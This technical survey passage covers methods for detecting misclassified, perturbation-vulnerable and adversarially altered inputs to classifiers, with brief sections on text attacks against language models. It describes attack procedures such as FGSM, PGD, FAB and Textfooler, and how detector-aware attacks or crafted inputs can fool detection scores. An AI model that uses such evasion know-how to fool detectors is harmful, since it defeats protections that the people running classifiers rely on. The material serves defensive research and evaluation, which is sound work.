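A misclassified input can have a high MSP and still lie close to the decision boundary if the network's outputs change steeply there. Yan and Weng therefore use the input margin as the confidence score and treat a small margin as a sign of a possible error. Their histograms show that misclassified images generally have smaller ℓ∞ margins than correctly classified ones, for a WideResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

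Their first estimate, RR-BS, uses a binary search. It uses the gradient to move every pixel value by the same amount in the direction that makes the predicted class less likely, and doubles the amount until the prediction changes. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the largest amount known to leave the prediction unchanged and the smallest known to change it. Suppose the prediction changes at a distance of 0.047. The search starts at 0.01 and doubles to 0.02, 0.04 and then 0.08, where the prediction changes. It then tries 0.06, 0.05, 0.045 and so on, approaching 0.047. As with any attack, the result can overestimate the input margin.

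RR-BS computes the gradient once but runs the network 25 more times per image. RR-Fast replaces the search with a linear estimate that needs only two runs and one gradient. Let d contain the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, and let h_i(t) be the logit of class i after a move of size t in direction d. RR-Fast estimates the slope of each logit from a single small step:

h_i′(0) ≈ (h_i(0.01) − h_i(0)) / 0.01

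It then extends all the logits as straight lines and finds where the first rival overtakes the predicted class ŷ:

r_fast = min over i ≠ ŷ of (h_ŷ(0) − h_i(0)) / (h_i′(0) − h_ŷ′(0))

The minimum includes only rival classes that are gaining on the predicted class, since the others never overtake it. The paper gives the denominator the opposite sign, but this is presumably a misprint, because it would exclude exactly the classes that are gaining.

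The numerator is the predicted class's logit minus another class's logit. When the other class is the one with the second-highest logit, this difference is the logit margin. The denominator is the rate at which the difference shrinks. A two-class example shows why this rate matters.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3.0 and 1.0 | 2.5 and 1.0 |
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Logits after a step of 0.01 | 2.8 and 1.2 | 2.45 and 1.05 |
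| Lead before and after | 2.0, then 1.6 | 1.5, then 1.4 |
| Loss of lead per unit of distance | 40 | 10 |
| Estimated margin | 2.0 / 40 = 0.05 | 1.5 / 10 = 0.15 |

MSP ranks image 1 as safer, while the input margin ranks image 2 as safer by a factor of three.

On real networks the linear estimate can be crude. In one ordinarily trained ResNet-18, the median estimated margin of correctly classified images was about 0.0009, so a step of 0.01 would usually go far past the boundary. This doesn't seem to harm detection much, though. On a CIFAR-10 network that Yan and Weng had trained for the purpose, RR-Fast had an AUROC of 0.957 at 825 images per second, compared with 0.959 at 60 for RR-BS, 0.963 at 18 for the FAB attack and 0.937 at 952 for MSP.

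### Radius Aware Training

If errors have small margins, training that increases margins might help detect them. Yan and Weng tested this on the ResNet-18 with adversarial training, which alters each training image to raise the loss, and with a reversed version that alters each image to lower the loss.

| Training | Median margin, correct (×10⁻⁴) | Median margin, wrong (×10⁻⁴) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
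| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed adversarial | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Adversarial training roughly quadrupled the median margin of correctly classified images and tripled that of misclassified ones, but AUROC hardly changed. AUROC depends only on how the margins rank, and multiplying them all by the same factor, as adversarial training nearly did, preserves the ranking. The gap between the medians grew, but the two groups overlapped about as much as before.

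Radius Aware Training (RAT) alters each training image according to whether the network currently classifies it correctly. It alters correctly classified images to raise the loss, as in adversarial training, and misclassified images to lower it. Learning from these altered images should push correctly classified inputs away from the decision boundary, while a misclassified input just on the wrong side of it gets little correction. Each alteration stays within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, and RAT adds the loss on the altered image to the ordinary loss on the original.

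Yan and Weng compared RAT with other methods, using a WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tuned the settings on a fifth of the test images and allowed small changes to each image before scoring it with MSP, ODIN or DOCTOR. Each cell gives AUROC, followed by AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.898 / 4.43 | 0.867 / 50.40 | 0.864 / 69.69 |
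| ODIN | 0.913 / 3.48 | 0.873 / 45.44 | 0.864 / 69.69 |
| DOCTOR | 0.887 / 5.54 | 0.871 / 47.51 | 0.864 / 69.79 |
| OpenMix | 0.955 / 2.01 | 0.902 / 34.39 | 0.867 / 65.53 |
| RAT with RR-BS | 0.959 / 1.60 | 0.893 / 39.10 | 0.847 / 71.85 |
| RAT with MSP | 0.937 / 2.36 | 0.894 / 41.11 | 0.868 / 64.99 |

RAT with RR-BS does best on CIFAR-10, but OpenMix does better on both measures on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the largest dataset tested, RR-BS does worse than ordinary MSP, even though RAT improved the classifier. The best results there come from using MSP on the RAT network. The input margin is therefore not generally a better score than MSP.

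The table also combines two changes, since the RAT rows use a different classifier from the first three rows and one of them also uses a different score. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, RR-BS had a higher AUROC than ODIN (0.926 against 0.913) but a worse AURC (4.08 against 3.48). An error near the top of the ranking adds to the risk at almost every level of coverage, so RR-BS probably gave a few misclassified inputs very large margins.

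Another comparison casts doubt on how much RAT adds to adversarial training. With the WideResNet, unlike with the ResNet-18, adversarial training alone raised the AUROC of RR-BS, from 0.926 to 0.955. RAT raised it to 0.959, but this further gain is smaller than the variation between runs. As the classifier fits its training data more closely, RAT may have few misclassified training images left to treat differently. The same shortage limits ConfidNet.

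### Benchmarks and larger models

Methods that change the classifier are difficult to compare by AUROC, because each classifier makes different errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) notes that a method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. The paper recommends AURC, which penalises the lost accuracy, and asks researchers to keep the architecture and training the same wherever the method allows.

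They then compared scores from several research fields, including MSP, entropy and ConfidNet. They also tested scores averaged over 50 runs of a network with some units randomly switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). The test images included tissue slides, wildlife-camera photographs, corrupted images and classes absent from training. MSP performed best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced score consistently beat MSP across datasets of medical images 28 to 512 pixels wide.

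Both benchmarks predate OpenMix and RR-BS, so they don't rule out a better method, but they suggest that a gain on CIFAR-10 alone is weak evidence of one. The ImageNet results for RR-BS, published in 2025, follow the same pattern.

Vision-language models need less training for each new task. CLIP, a widely used one, converts images and text into vectors. It classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of short texts, one for each class, and a softmax over the similarities gives an MSP. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (Zeng, Cheng et al., 2025) tested how well this MSP finds errors on ImageNet. Its AUROC was only 0.697 without task-specific training. CoOp, an existing method that learns part of each class's text from a few labelled images, raised it to 0.816 with one image per class and 0.828 with sixteen.

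Zeng and colleagues developed a method for detecting errors. It takes random crops of each training image, treats the crop least similar to its class text as a stand-in for a misclassified image, and trains the model to match that crop with extra "negative" texts instead of any class. With sixteen images per class, the method had an AUROC of 0.831, compared with 0.828 for CoOp. Nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from ordinary adaptation to the task. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but unaltered photographs, the new method scored 0.774 and CoOp 0.772.

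Large pretrained models don't remove the need for a good classifier. On CIFAR-10, the adapted CLIP model had an AUROC of 0.931. A conventional network had an AUROC of 0.928 with MSP, and 0.948 when trained with FMFP, a method that makes its confidence more reliable.

### Confident errors far from the boundary

Input D in the one-dimensional example is a confident error far from the boundary. It scores higher than the correct input B on both MSP and the input margin, so a detector that uses either score can catch D only by flagging B too. Checking whether the prediction stays the same under small perturbations would not help.

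Zhu and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to associate suits with adults, and so may confidently call a child in a suit an adult. Small changes to the pixels leave the suit clearly visible, so the wrong prediction could be as stable as a correct one. Training on counterexamples might correct the association, but a score computed from the existing network would still reflect it.

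To study confident errors, Yan and Weng kept only the predictions whose MSP exceeded a threshold. As they raised the threshold, the AUROC of every score fell. The AUROC of the input margin fell least, so the margin detects some errors that MSP misses, namely inputs that lie near the decision boundary despite their high probability.

No score can perfectly separate correctly classified from misclassified inputs if their distributions overlap. Granese and colleagues prove that a detector's false positive rate and the share of misclassified inputs it misses add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap). For a detector that uses a single score, the same limit holds with TV measured between the score's distributions for the two groups. If a tenth of misclassified inputs have scores distributed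 exactly like those of correctly classified inputs, TV is at most 0.9, so the two rates add up to at least 10%. Telling those inputs apart from correctly classified ones requires information that the score doesn't contain, such as the output of a second classifier that makes different mistakes or the judgement of a person who can recognise the true class.

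## Detecting clean inputs that a small change would flip

A detector of vulnerable inputs must estimate whether any change of size ε or less would alter the classifier's prediction. It is useful only if the classifier is robust on some inputs and vulnerable on others. At ε = 8/255, this is true of adversarially trained networks such as PA20 but not of ordinary ones.

Computing the exact input margin is intractable and attacking every input is slow, so the detector needs a score that is faster to compute. CLEVER, a score by Weng and colleagues, estimates how quickly the network's outputs can change near an input, without running attacks. But it relies on random sampling, and Ngnawé and colleagues note that a good approximation still takes a lot of computation. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adapts the idea to attacks that remove a person from a vision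 system's output, and presents its score only as a guide to how much computation an attack will take.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues propose using the logit margin, which can replace the input margin if the two rank inputs in the same order. They call a network margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) if and only if d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

The one-dimensional classifier from the earlier example is margin-consistent, because its input margin is |x| and its logit margin is 10|x|. At ε = 0.1, an input is vulnerable exactly when its logit margin is at most 1. The two images used earlier to illustrate RR-Fast violate margin consistency, because image 1 has a larger logit margin than image 2 (2.0 versus 1.5) but a smaller estimated input margin (0.05 versus 0.15).

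Ngnawé and colleagues prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for the detector to separate vulnerable inputs from the rest. A network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, there is a threshold λ such that the vulnerable inputs are exactly those with a logit margin of at most λ.

The two images show why the converse holds. At ε = 0.05, image 1 is vulnerable and image 2 is robust, but any threshold that flags image 1 must be at least 2.0, so it also flags image 2. The same failure occurs for any pair whose order differs between the two margins, when ε equals the pair's smaller input margin.

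For the other direction, take a finite set of inputs and any ε. Among the vulnerable inputs, pick the one with the largest input margin and let λ be its logit margin. Every other vulnerable input has an input margin no larger than this one's, so by margin consistency its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust input has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

A limit on how fast the logits can change doesn't guarantee margin consistency. If the gap d_out between the two largest logits can shrink by at most L per unit of distance, the input margin is at least d_out/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) credits this proven radius to Tsuzuku and colleagues. With L = 40, the proven radii of images 1 and 2 are 0.05 and 0.0375. Both are valid lower bounds, but they rank the images in the wrong order.

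### Results on robust networks

No real network is perfectly margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how close a network comes. τ is the share of input pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

They tested 19 adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, most of them from RobustBench. An image counted as vulnerable if FAB's estimate of its input margin was at most 8/255. The table shows six of the networks, labeled as in the paper.

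| Network | Dataset | Robust accuracy | Kendall's τ | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA11 | CIFAR-100 | 28.9% | 0.85 | 0.980 | 12.4% |
| PA20 | CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 0.78 | 0.977 | 14.4% |
| MD0 | CIFAR-10 | 36.9% | 0.75 | 0.954 | 23.2% |
| MR0 | CIFAR-10 | 39.1% | 0.68 | 0.930 | 29.8% |
| XU80 | CIFAR-10 | 63.9% | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
| DI0 | CIFAR-10 | 41.4% | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |

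For the 30 networks other than XU80 and DI0, τ ranges from 0.68 to 0.85 and AUROC from 0.930 to 0.980. PA20's τ of 0.78, for example, means that the two margins rank 89% of all image pairs in the same order. AUROC can be high even when τ is well below 1 because it ignores errors in ranking two vulnerable images or two robust ones. It uses only pairs with one image from each group, and the images in those pairs tend to be further apart in margin.

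At a threshold that catches 95% of PA20's vulnerable images, the detector also flags 14.4% of the robust ones (its FPR@95). Since 28% to 39% of the images are vulnerable by the earlier count, between 72% and 81% of the flags would be correct. That may be good enough for choosing which inputs to attack more thoroughly or send to a formal verifier, a use that Ngnawé and colleagues suggest.

The method also works in other settings. On ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, with ε = 0.5, AUROC was between 0.956 and 0.990. On five ImageNet networks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 1,000 test images, it was between 0.910 and 0.963. Catching 95% of the vulnerable ImageNet images also meant flagging 25% to 36% of the robust ones (FPR@95).

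All of these results are measured against FAB's estimates, so when FAB misses a nearby boundary, a correct flag is counted as a false alarm. Computing the logit margin doesn't require an attack, but verifying margin consistency does, and Ngnawé and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify it for a network that attacks seldom break.

### When the two margins disagree

The logit margin is a poor detector for DI0 and XU80. At the threshold that catches 95% of the vulnerable images, it also flags more than four fifths of the robust ones. A lack of robustness doesn't explain these failures, because XU80 has higher robust accuracy than PA20. Across all the networks, Ngnawé and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation didn't depend on robust accuracy.

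The last layer also accounts for little of the mismatch. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance in feature space, which allows for unequal gaps between the weight vectors, raised AUROC from 0.675 to 0.708 for DI0 and from 0.833 to 0.843 for XU80. Most of the mismatch must therefore arise in the earlier layers, which convert pixels into features.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when these layers locally preserve distances up to a fixed scale (an isometry), at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. The nearest boundary point in pixel space then corresponds to the nearest one in feature space, and the two distances are proportional. The scale must also be about the same for all inputs, since otherwise a large distance in feature space could come from a small one in pixel space.

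To test the idea, they measured how far each image's features moved when FAB changed the image just enough to flip the prediction. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin, as an isometry would imply. But a correlation is weaker than an isometry, so the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

DI0 and XU80 both come from training methods designed to enlarge the input margin directly. These methods might change the input margins without changing the logits to match. However, DI02, apparently the counterpart of DI0 for ℓ2 attacks, has an AUROC of 0.959, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

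Very long training is another possible cause. When training continues after the network fits its training data perfectly, the features of each class tend to converge on a single point, which is called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images of a class would have the same features and therefore the same logit margin, even if their distances from the boundary differed. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks don't collapse completely, and that the detector uses the remaining differences between images.

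Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, apply margin consistency to microscope slides of lung tumours. They use low logit margins to identify fragile classifications and give those slides more weight in training. They report a Kendall correlation of 0.88 in training but only 0.64 in validation, which suggests that anyone relying on such a correlation should measure it on new data. Both figures measure agreement between the features and the logits, which is a weaker test than comparing the logits with distances in the input, because a linear last layer already ties the logits closely to the features.

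### Learning a pseudo-margin

Even when the logits rank images badly, the features may still contain the information needed to rank them well. For DI0 and XU80, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features, much as ConfidNet predicts the true-class probability:

1. Take 5,000 random training images and estimate their input margins with an attack.
2. Set 1,000 of them aside for validation.
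3. Train five fully connected layers on the features of the rest, to minimise the squared difference between their output and the estimated margin.
4. Use the output, the pseudo-margin, in place of the logit margin.

| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.6% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.1% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.4% |
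| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.0% |

The improvement shows that both networks' features contain much more information about the input margin than the logit margin does. With this improvement, XU80 performs about as well as the weaker of the other 30 networks, but DI0 still flags half of its robust images. The method requires running thousands of attacks in advance, but then adds little computation for each new input. Any error in the attack's estimates becomes part of the training target.

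### Estimating robust accuracy from 500 images

The logit margin can also reduce the computation needed to evaluate a whole network's robustness. Ngnawé and colleagues estimate the input margins of 500 random test images and choose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy measured on them. They then estimate robust accuracy on all 10,000 images by counting those that the network classifies correctly with a logit margin above the threshold. Without labels, the same procedure can estimate the share of vulnerable inputs in a large dataset.

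For most of the networks, the average error was below two percentage points with as few as 300 attacked images. DI0 and XU80 again gave poor estimates. The total can be accurate even when many individual decisions are wrong, because missed vulnerable images and false alarms cancel out in the count.

The saving over a simpler method may also be modest. An experimenter could skip the logit margin, attack 300 random images and report their robust accuracy. If the true robust accuracy were 50%, sampling error alone would put this estimate off by about 2.3 percentage points on average.

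### Predicting vulnerability for an unseen network

Ngnawé and colleagues assume access to the classifier's logits or features. Raina and Gales instead try to identify attackable images for a target network that they did not use to train their detectors. They train a small detector on the features of each of three other networks, a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet. Each detector learns to predict whether FGSM, the single-step attack, can change that network's classification of an image within a given distance. For a new image, they average the three predicted probabilities.

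This average can't reflect what is peculiar to the target, so they focus on "universally" attackable images, which are attackable on every network considered. They raise the average to a power because they expect fewer images to be attackable on all networks as the number of networks grows. This doesn't change the ranking of the images, so it doesn't affect the best F1 they report.

The target was a WideResNet. The baselines use MSP, either from the target or averaged over the other three networks. Each cell gives the best F1.

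| Images to detect | Dataset | MSP of target | MSP of other three | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| Attackable on all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
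| Robust on all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

The detector finds attackable images about as well as MSP, which needs no training. It is much better than MSP at finding images that are robust on all four networks, although its F1 of 0.251 still means many errors. Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance from the boundary, but of these results, only the gap on robust images supports that conclusion.

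A more serious doubt is whether the labels reflect how easily an image can be flipped. The WideResNet's 96.2% accuracy is typical of ordinary training, and RobustBench lists 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 for an ordinary network of this architecture. Yet Raina and Gales find images that FGSM can't flip at about 13/255, their threshold for "attackable". A stronger attack would probably flip nearly all of them, so the detector predicts which images resist a weak attack.

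Results with another attack fit this reading. Raina and Gales lowered the thresholds to 0.03 for attackable images and 0.10 for robust ones when they measured the margins with eight-step PGD. The F1 for detecting images robust on all four networks then fell from 0.251 to 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.565 to 0.233 on CIFAR-100, perhaps because very few such images remained.

The ranking may still be useful where misjudging one image does little harm, as when choosing training images to attack. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it attacks every training image. Raina and Gales found that attacking only the 40% of images ranked most attackable gave a competitive gain in robustness. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes similar methods that choose images by logit margin, loss or entropy. Because the true class is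 known during training, the paper's logit margin is the true class's logit minus the strongest rival's, and is negative for misclassified images.

*OTI* (2026) argues that Raina and Gales's detector and two newer scores still depend on the models used to build them, and it aims to measure attackability from the image alone. Such a measure can at best describe a tendency across networks, because the same image can be robust on one network and vulnerable on another.

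### Text

Text has no obvious equivalent of the ε-ball. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* measures the size of a change by how far it moves the text in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Each attack also limits the allowed edits, for example to replacing words with synonyms. The attackability of a text is the smallest distance at which an allowed edit changes the prediction.

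Raina and Gales trained their detectors on three language models (BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa) and tested them on a fourth, Electra. When the labels in both training and testing came from Textfooler, an attack that substitutes words, the detector identified attackable texts better than Electra's own confidence did. Its F1 was 0.461 versus 0.244 on film reviews, and 0.516 versus 0.457 on tweets labelled by emotion.

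The advantage disappeared when the test labels came from another attack, BAE. On film reviews, the detector and both confidence baselines had an F1 of 0.555 for texts attackable on all four models. Identical scores would be expected if each method's best threshold flagged every review, in which case none of them had learned anything useful about BAE.

How easily one of the two attacks flips a text barely predicts how easily the other does. The rank correlation between their minimum distances was below 0.2 for every model and dataset, whereas for images the correlations between FGSM and PGD were at least 0.84. On Electra, four attacks with their default settings each changed between 61% and 76% of the correct predictions, but together they changed 97%. Raina and Gales attribute this to the different edits that the attacks allow. A text that Textfooler can't flip may therefore be easy to flip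 with edits that Textfooler doesn't use, so anyone who calls a text robust has to specify which edits it is robust to.

### Rotations, shifts and weather

The input margin measures only the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Two images can have the same margin even if the prediction changes in only one small region near the first but in most directions around the second. An attacker needs only one error, but when changes come from a tilted camera or bad weather, how often they cause an error matters more.

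Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, create variants of each image by rotating it by a random angle of up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to three pixels in each direction. An image's "neighbour accuracy" is the share of these variants, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. They call an image weak if its neighbour accuracy is below a cutoff of 0.75 or 0.5.

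Weakness in this sense differs from vulnerability in two ways. First, an image counts as strong if only one variant in fifty changes the prediction, although an attacker who could choose the rotation would succeed. Second, neighbour accuracy is measured against the true class, so a misclassified image whose variants all receive the same wrong class counts as weak even though its prediction never changes.

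Ordinary networks have both weak and strong images, so this task doesn't require adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, 42% of the test images had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75, and 20% had one below 0.5. The estimates are rough near the cutoff because, with 50 variants per image, a neighbour accuracy of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.06.

Weak images tend to lie near the boundaries between classes in feature space. Zhong and colleagues divided each image's distance from the centre of its own class by its distance from the nearest other centre. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average was 0.80 for weak images and 0.56 for strong ones. They built two detectors for weak images. DeepRobust-W is a small network that reads the classifier's features, trained on images whose neighbour accuracy they have already measured. DeepRobust-B needs only the classifier's answers. It creates 15 variants of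 a new image and computes

λ = Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the share of variants assigned to class i. If all 15 receive the same class, λ is 1. If 12 are "cat" and three are "dog", λ is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A low value marks the image as weak.

Across three architectures and three datasets, DeepRobust-W had an average F1 of 0.769 at the 0.75 cutoff and 0.611 at 0.5, while DeepRobust-B had 0.965 and 0.729. DeepRobust-B's success is not very surprising, because it repeats on a smaller scale the measurement that produced the labels. It has no access to the true class, however, so it misses images whose variants are consistently misclassified. In the tests, it took about half a millisecond for the 15 variants.

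Their comparison with confidence is less convincing. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, flagging images with low MSP had an F1 of 0.376, below the 0.488 for flagging images at random. But the MSP cutoff flagged only 1,424 images, of which 86% were weak, whereas the random baseline flagged 4,608, of which 51% were weak. A looser MSP cutoff would have caught more weak images and might well have beaten the random baseline. Zhong and colleagues do report, though, that many high-confidence images are weak, and a low-confidence rule can't flag these without also flagging many strong images.

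DeepRobust-W was also tested on three networks that steer a simulated car, with added rain and fog as the variants. A predicted steering angle counted as correct if it was close enough to the right one. Of the scenes with correct predictions in clear weather, 45.8% had a neighbour accuracy below 0.75. The detector's highest F1 was 0.789.

### What each method requires

| Method | Preparation | Work per new input | Meaning of a flag |
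|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin (Ngnawé and colleagues) | A robust network, and some attacked images to check consistency and set the threshold | One pass | A small change probably flips this network's prediction |
| Pseudo-margin (Ngnawé and colleagues) | A robust network and about 5,000 attacked images | One pass and a small extra network | The same |
| Attackability detector (Raina and Gales) | Several other networks, with attacked images for each | One pass through each of those networks | Networks in general are easy to fool on this input |
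| DeepRobust-W (Zhong and colleagues) | The classifier's features and 50 variants of each training image | One pass and a small extra network | The network often misclassifies natural variants |
| DeepRobust-B (Zhong and colleagues) | A threshold set on labelled images | 15 passes | The network gives natural variants different classes |

Readers can't rank these methods by their published scores, because each study defines the positives differently and F1 also depends on how common they are. For an operator of a robust network who is concerned about small pixel changes, the logit margin is the natural first choice if a check confirms that the network is margin-consistent. A small sample can be enough for this check, since Ngnawé and colleagues found that estimates of τ vary little with sample size. None of the methods proves that an unflagged input is safe.

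### Correct but fragile answers in foundation models

Researchers have begun to study the same problem in large pretrained models. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers language models that answer multiple-choice questions and CLIP models that classify images. Average accuracy can hide correct answers that are close to being wrong, and it doesn't show which wrong answers the model is shifting towards.

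For each altered question, they compute Δ, the score of the correct option minus the highest score among the others. A weight then picks out fragile answers:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(γ − Δ)/κ))

The weight is close to 1 when Δ is well below the buffer γ and close to 0 when Δ is well above it, and κ controls how sharp the transition is. Suppose γ is 0.5, κ is 0.1, and the model gives the three options of a question probabilities of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.10, where the first option is correct. Then Δ is 0.13 and the weight is 0.98, so the model's answer counts as fragile even though it is right. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, Δ would be 2.55 and the weight almost zero, so the answer would not count as fragile.

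Li and colleagues multiply the probability on each wrong option by this weight and average the results in a matrix, with one column for each correct option and one row for each option that receives probability. The column with the largest total corresponds to the correct option that loses the most probability. The spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, is high when the lost probability follows a consistent pattern. FragileFlow adds this norm and a term that rewards stable outputs to the training loss. Li and colleagues also use the spectral norm measured in the sample to prove a bound on the largest expected column total for new data. The bound is looser when training has moved the model further from its starting distribution and when the rarest option has few examples.

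They tested three language models on two question sets, altering the inputs with typing errors, distracting text and changes of format. They added FragileFlow to each of three existing training methods, for 18 comparisons in total. Both measures of lost probability fell in all 18, and accuracy on the worst-performing option rose in 16. Many of these gains are small compared with the variation between runs. For Mistral-7B on one question set, accuracy on the worst option rose from 60.8% to 64.3%, with standard deviations of more than four points over three runs.

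The gains on images were smaller still. A CLIP model adapted with adversarial training classified 67.6% of a set of texture photographs correctly, but only 22.7% after a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255. With FragileFlow, accuracy under the same attack was between 22.3% and 22.7%. FragileFlow reduced the probability that fragile predictions gave to wrong classes, but hardly changed how many predictions the attack could flip.

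FragileFlow is a training method, and computing Δ requires knowing the correct option, so Δ can't flag new questions without modification. Replacing the correct option with the predicted one would turn Δ into the logit margin. Whether the logit margin ranks questions by how easily a rewording changes the answer would need to be tested separately, and the differing results across text attacks suggest that the outcome would depend on the kind of rewording.

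### Inputs crafted to mislead the score

A vulnerability detector is meant for clean inputs, but in principle it should also flag inputs that an attacker has already altered. If an attacker changes a prediction by moving an image a distance of at most ε, undoing the change restores the original prediction. The altered image is therefore also within ε of the decision boundary, so a perfect detector would flag it.

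Ngnawé and colleagues checked the logit margins of the adversarial examples that FAB had produced while estimating the input margins. For PA20, 99% of these examples had a logit margin of at most 0.14, far below the detection threshold of 1.69. The gap was narrowest for the network CU80, where 99% had a margin of at most 1.32 and the threshold was 2.02. So each network's threshold would have flagged nearly all of its adversarial examples.

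However, FAB is an easy test because it stops on or just past the boundary, where the two largest logits are almost equal. An attacker with a larger budget could go further into the wrong class, where the logit margin is usually higher.

Ngnawé and colleagues measured margin consistency only on unaltered test images and leave crafted inputs to future research. If it also held for altered images, it might still protect the detector. An attacker who knows the score could search for an image that is near the boundary but has a large logit margin in the wrong class. Even with a τ of 0.85, the logit margin puts about 7% of pairs of clean images in the wrong order, and an attacker needs only one altered image on which the two margins disagree.

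## Detecting inputs that have been adversarially altered

A detector of adversarial examples has no access to the clean original, so it has to rely on an assumption about the traces that attacks leave. Designers have tried four main assumptions: that attacks change a network's internal activations in a recognisable way, move the image away from the training data, stop working when the image is simplified, or leave the image unusually close to the decision boundary.

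The figures below come from tests with two kinds of attack. A fixed attack targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attack tries to fool both the classifier and the detector, so it is a much harder test of the detector.

### Training a network on attacked activations

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein et al., 2017) attaches a small convolutional network to one of the classifier's layers. The network takes that layer's activations as input and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial.

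1. Train the classifier on clean images and freeze its weights.
2. Attack every training image, which gives a second set of the same size.
3. Run both sets through the classifier and take the activations at the chosen layer.
4. Train the detector to output 0 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones.

Training therefore requires one attack per training image, but at test time the detector adds only a small network to the classifier's normal pass. The detector can work only if attacks alter the activations in regular ways. Metzen and colleagues suggest that they might, because an attack moves an image slightly away from where real images lie, towards a nearby class boundary, and a small network may be able to learn those directions.

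On CIFAR-10, with fixed attacks and equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. If its errors were evenly split between clean and attacked images, a detector with 90% accuracy would wrongly flag one clean image in ten, which is far too many where attacks are rare.

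The results also depend on which attack produced the training images. On ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on FGSM images had an accuracy of 89% on FGSM but only 61% on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps to the nearest estimated boundary. A detector trained on the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool had accuracies of 81% to 91% on all five fixed attacks. A detector trained on a weak ℓ2 attack did no better than chance on that same attack, but one trained on the attack with three times the budget recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave a detectable trace that the first detector had not learned.

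When Metzen and colleagues designed the attack to fool the detector as well as the classifier, the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about chance. Training the detector against such attacks brought its accuracy back above 70%.

All the negatives in these tests are unaltered images, so the tests don't show whether the detector would also flag images with harmless noise, as Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*.

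### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector trained on one network's activations is of little use once the operator replaces that network, because another network represents the same image differently. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to keep most of the old detector:

1. Take the activations at several stages of the old network and convert each stage's activations into a vector of fixed length.
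2. Give each pair of vectors a weight based on their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular), treating negative values as 0. Add 1 to each vector's weight with itself, then scale the weights so that each vector's add up to 1.
3. Train a graph network, which mixes the vectors according to these weights, and a final layer that outputs the detection score.
4. For the new network, freeze the graph network and the final layer. Train only the conversion into vectors and a "rectifier", which corrects each new vector by a limited amount, with the old network's vector for the same image as a guide.

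If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, each has a weight of 2 with itself and 0.5 with the other, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after scaling. The weights differ from image to image, so the detector can respond to unusual relations between stages as well as to unusual activations.

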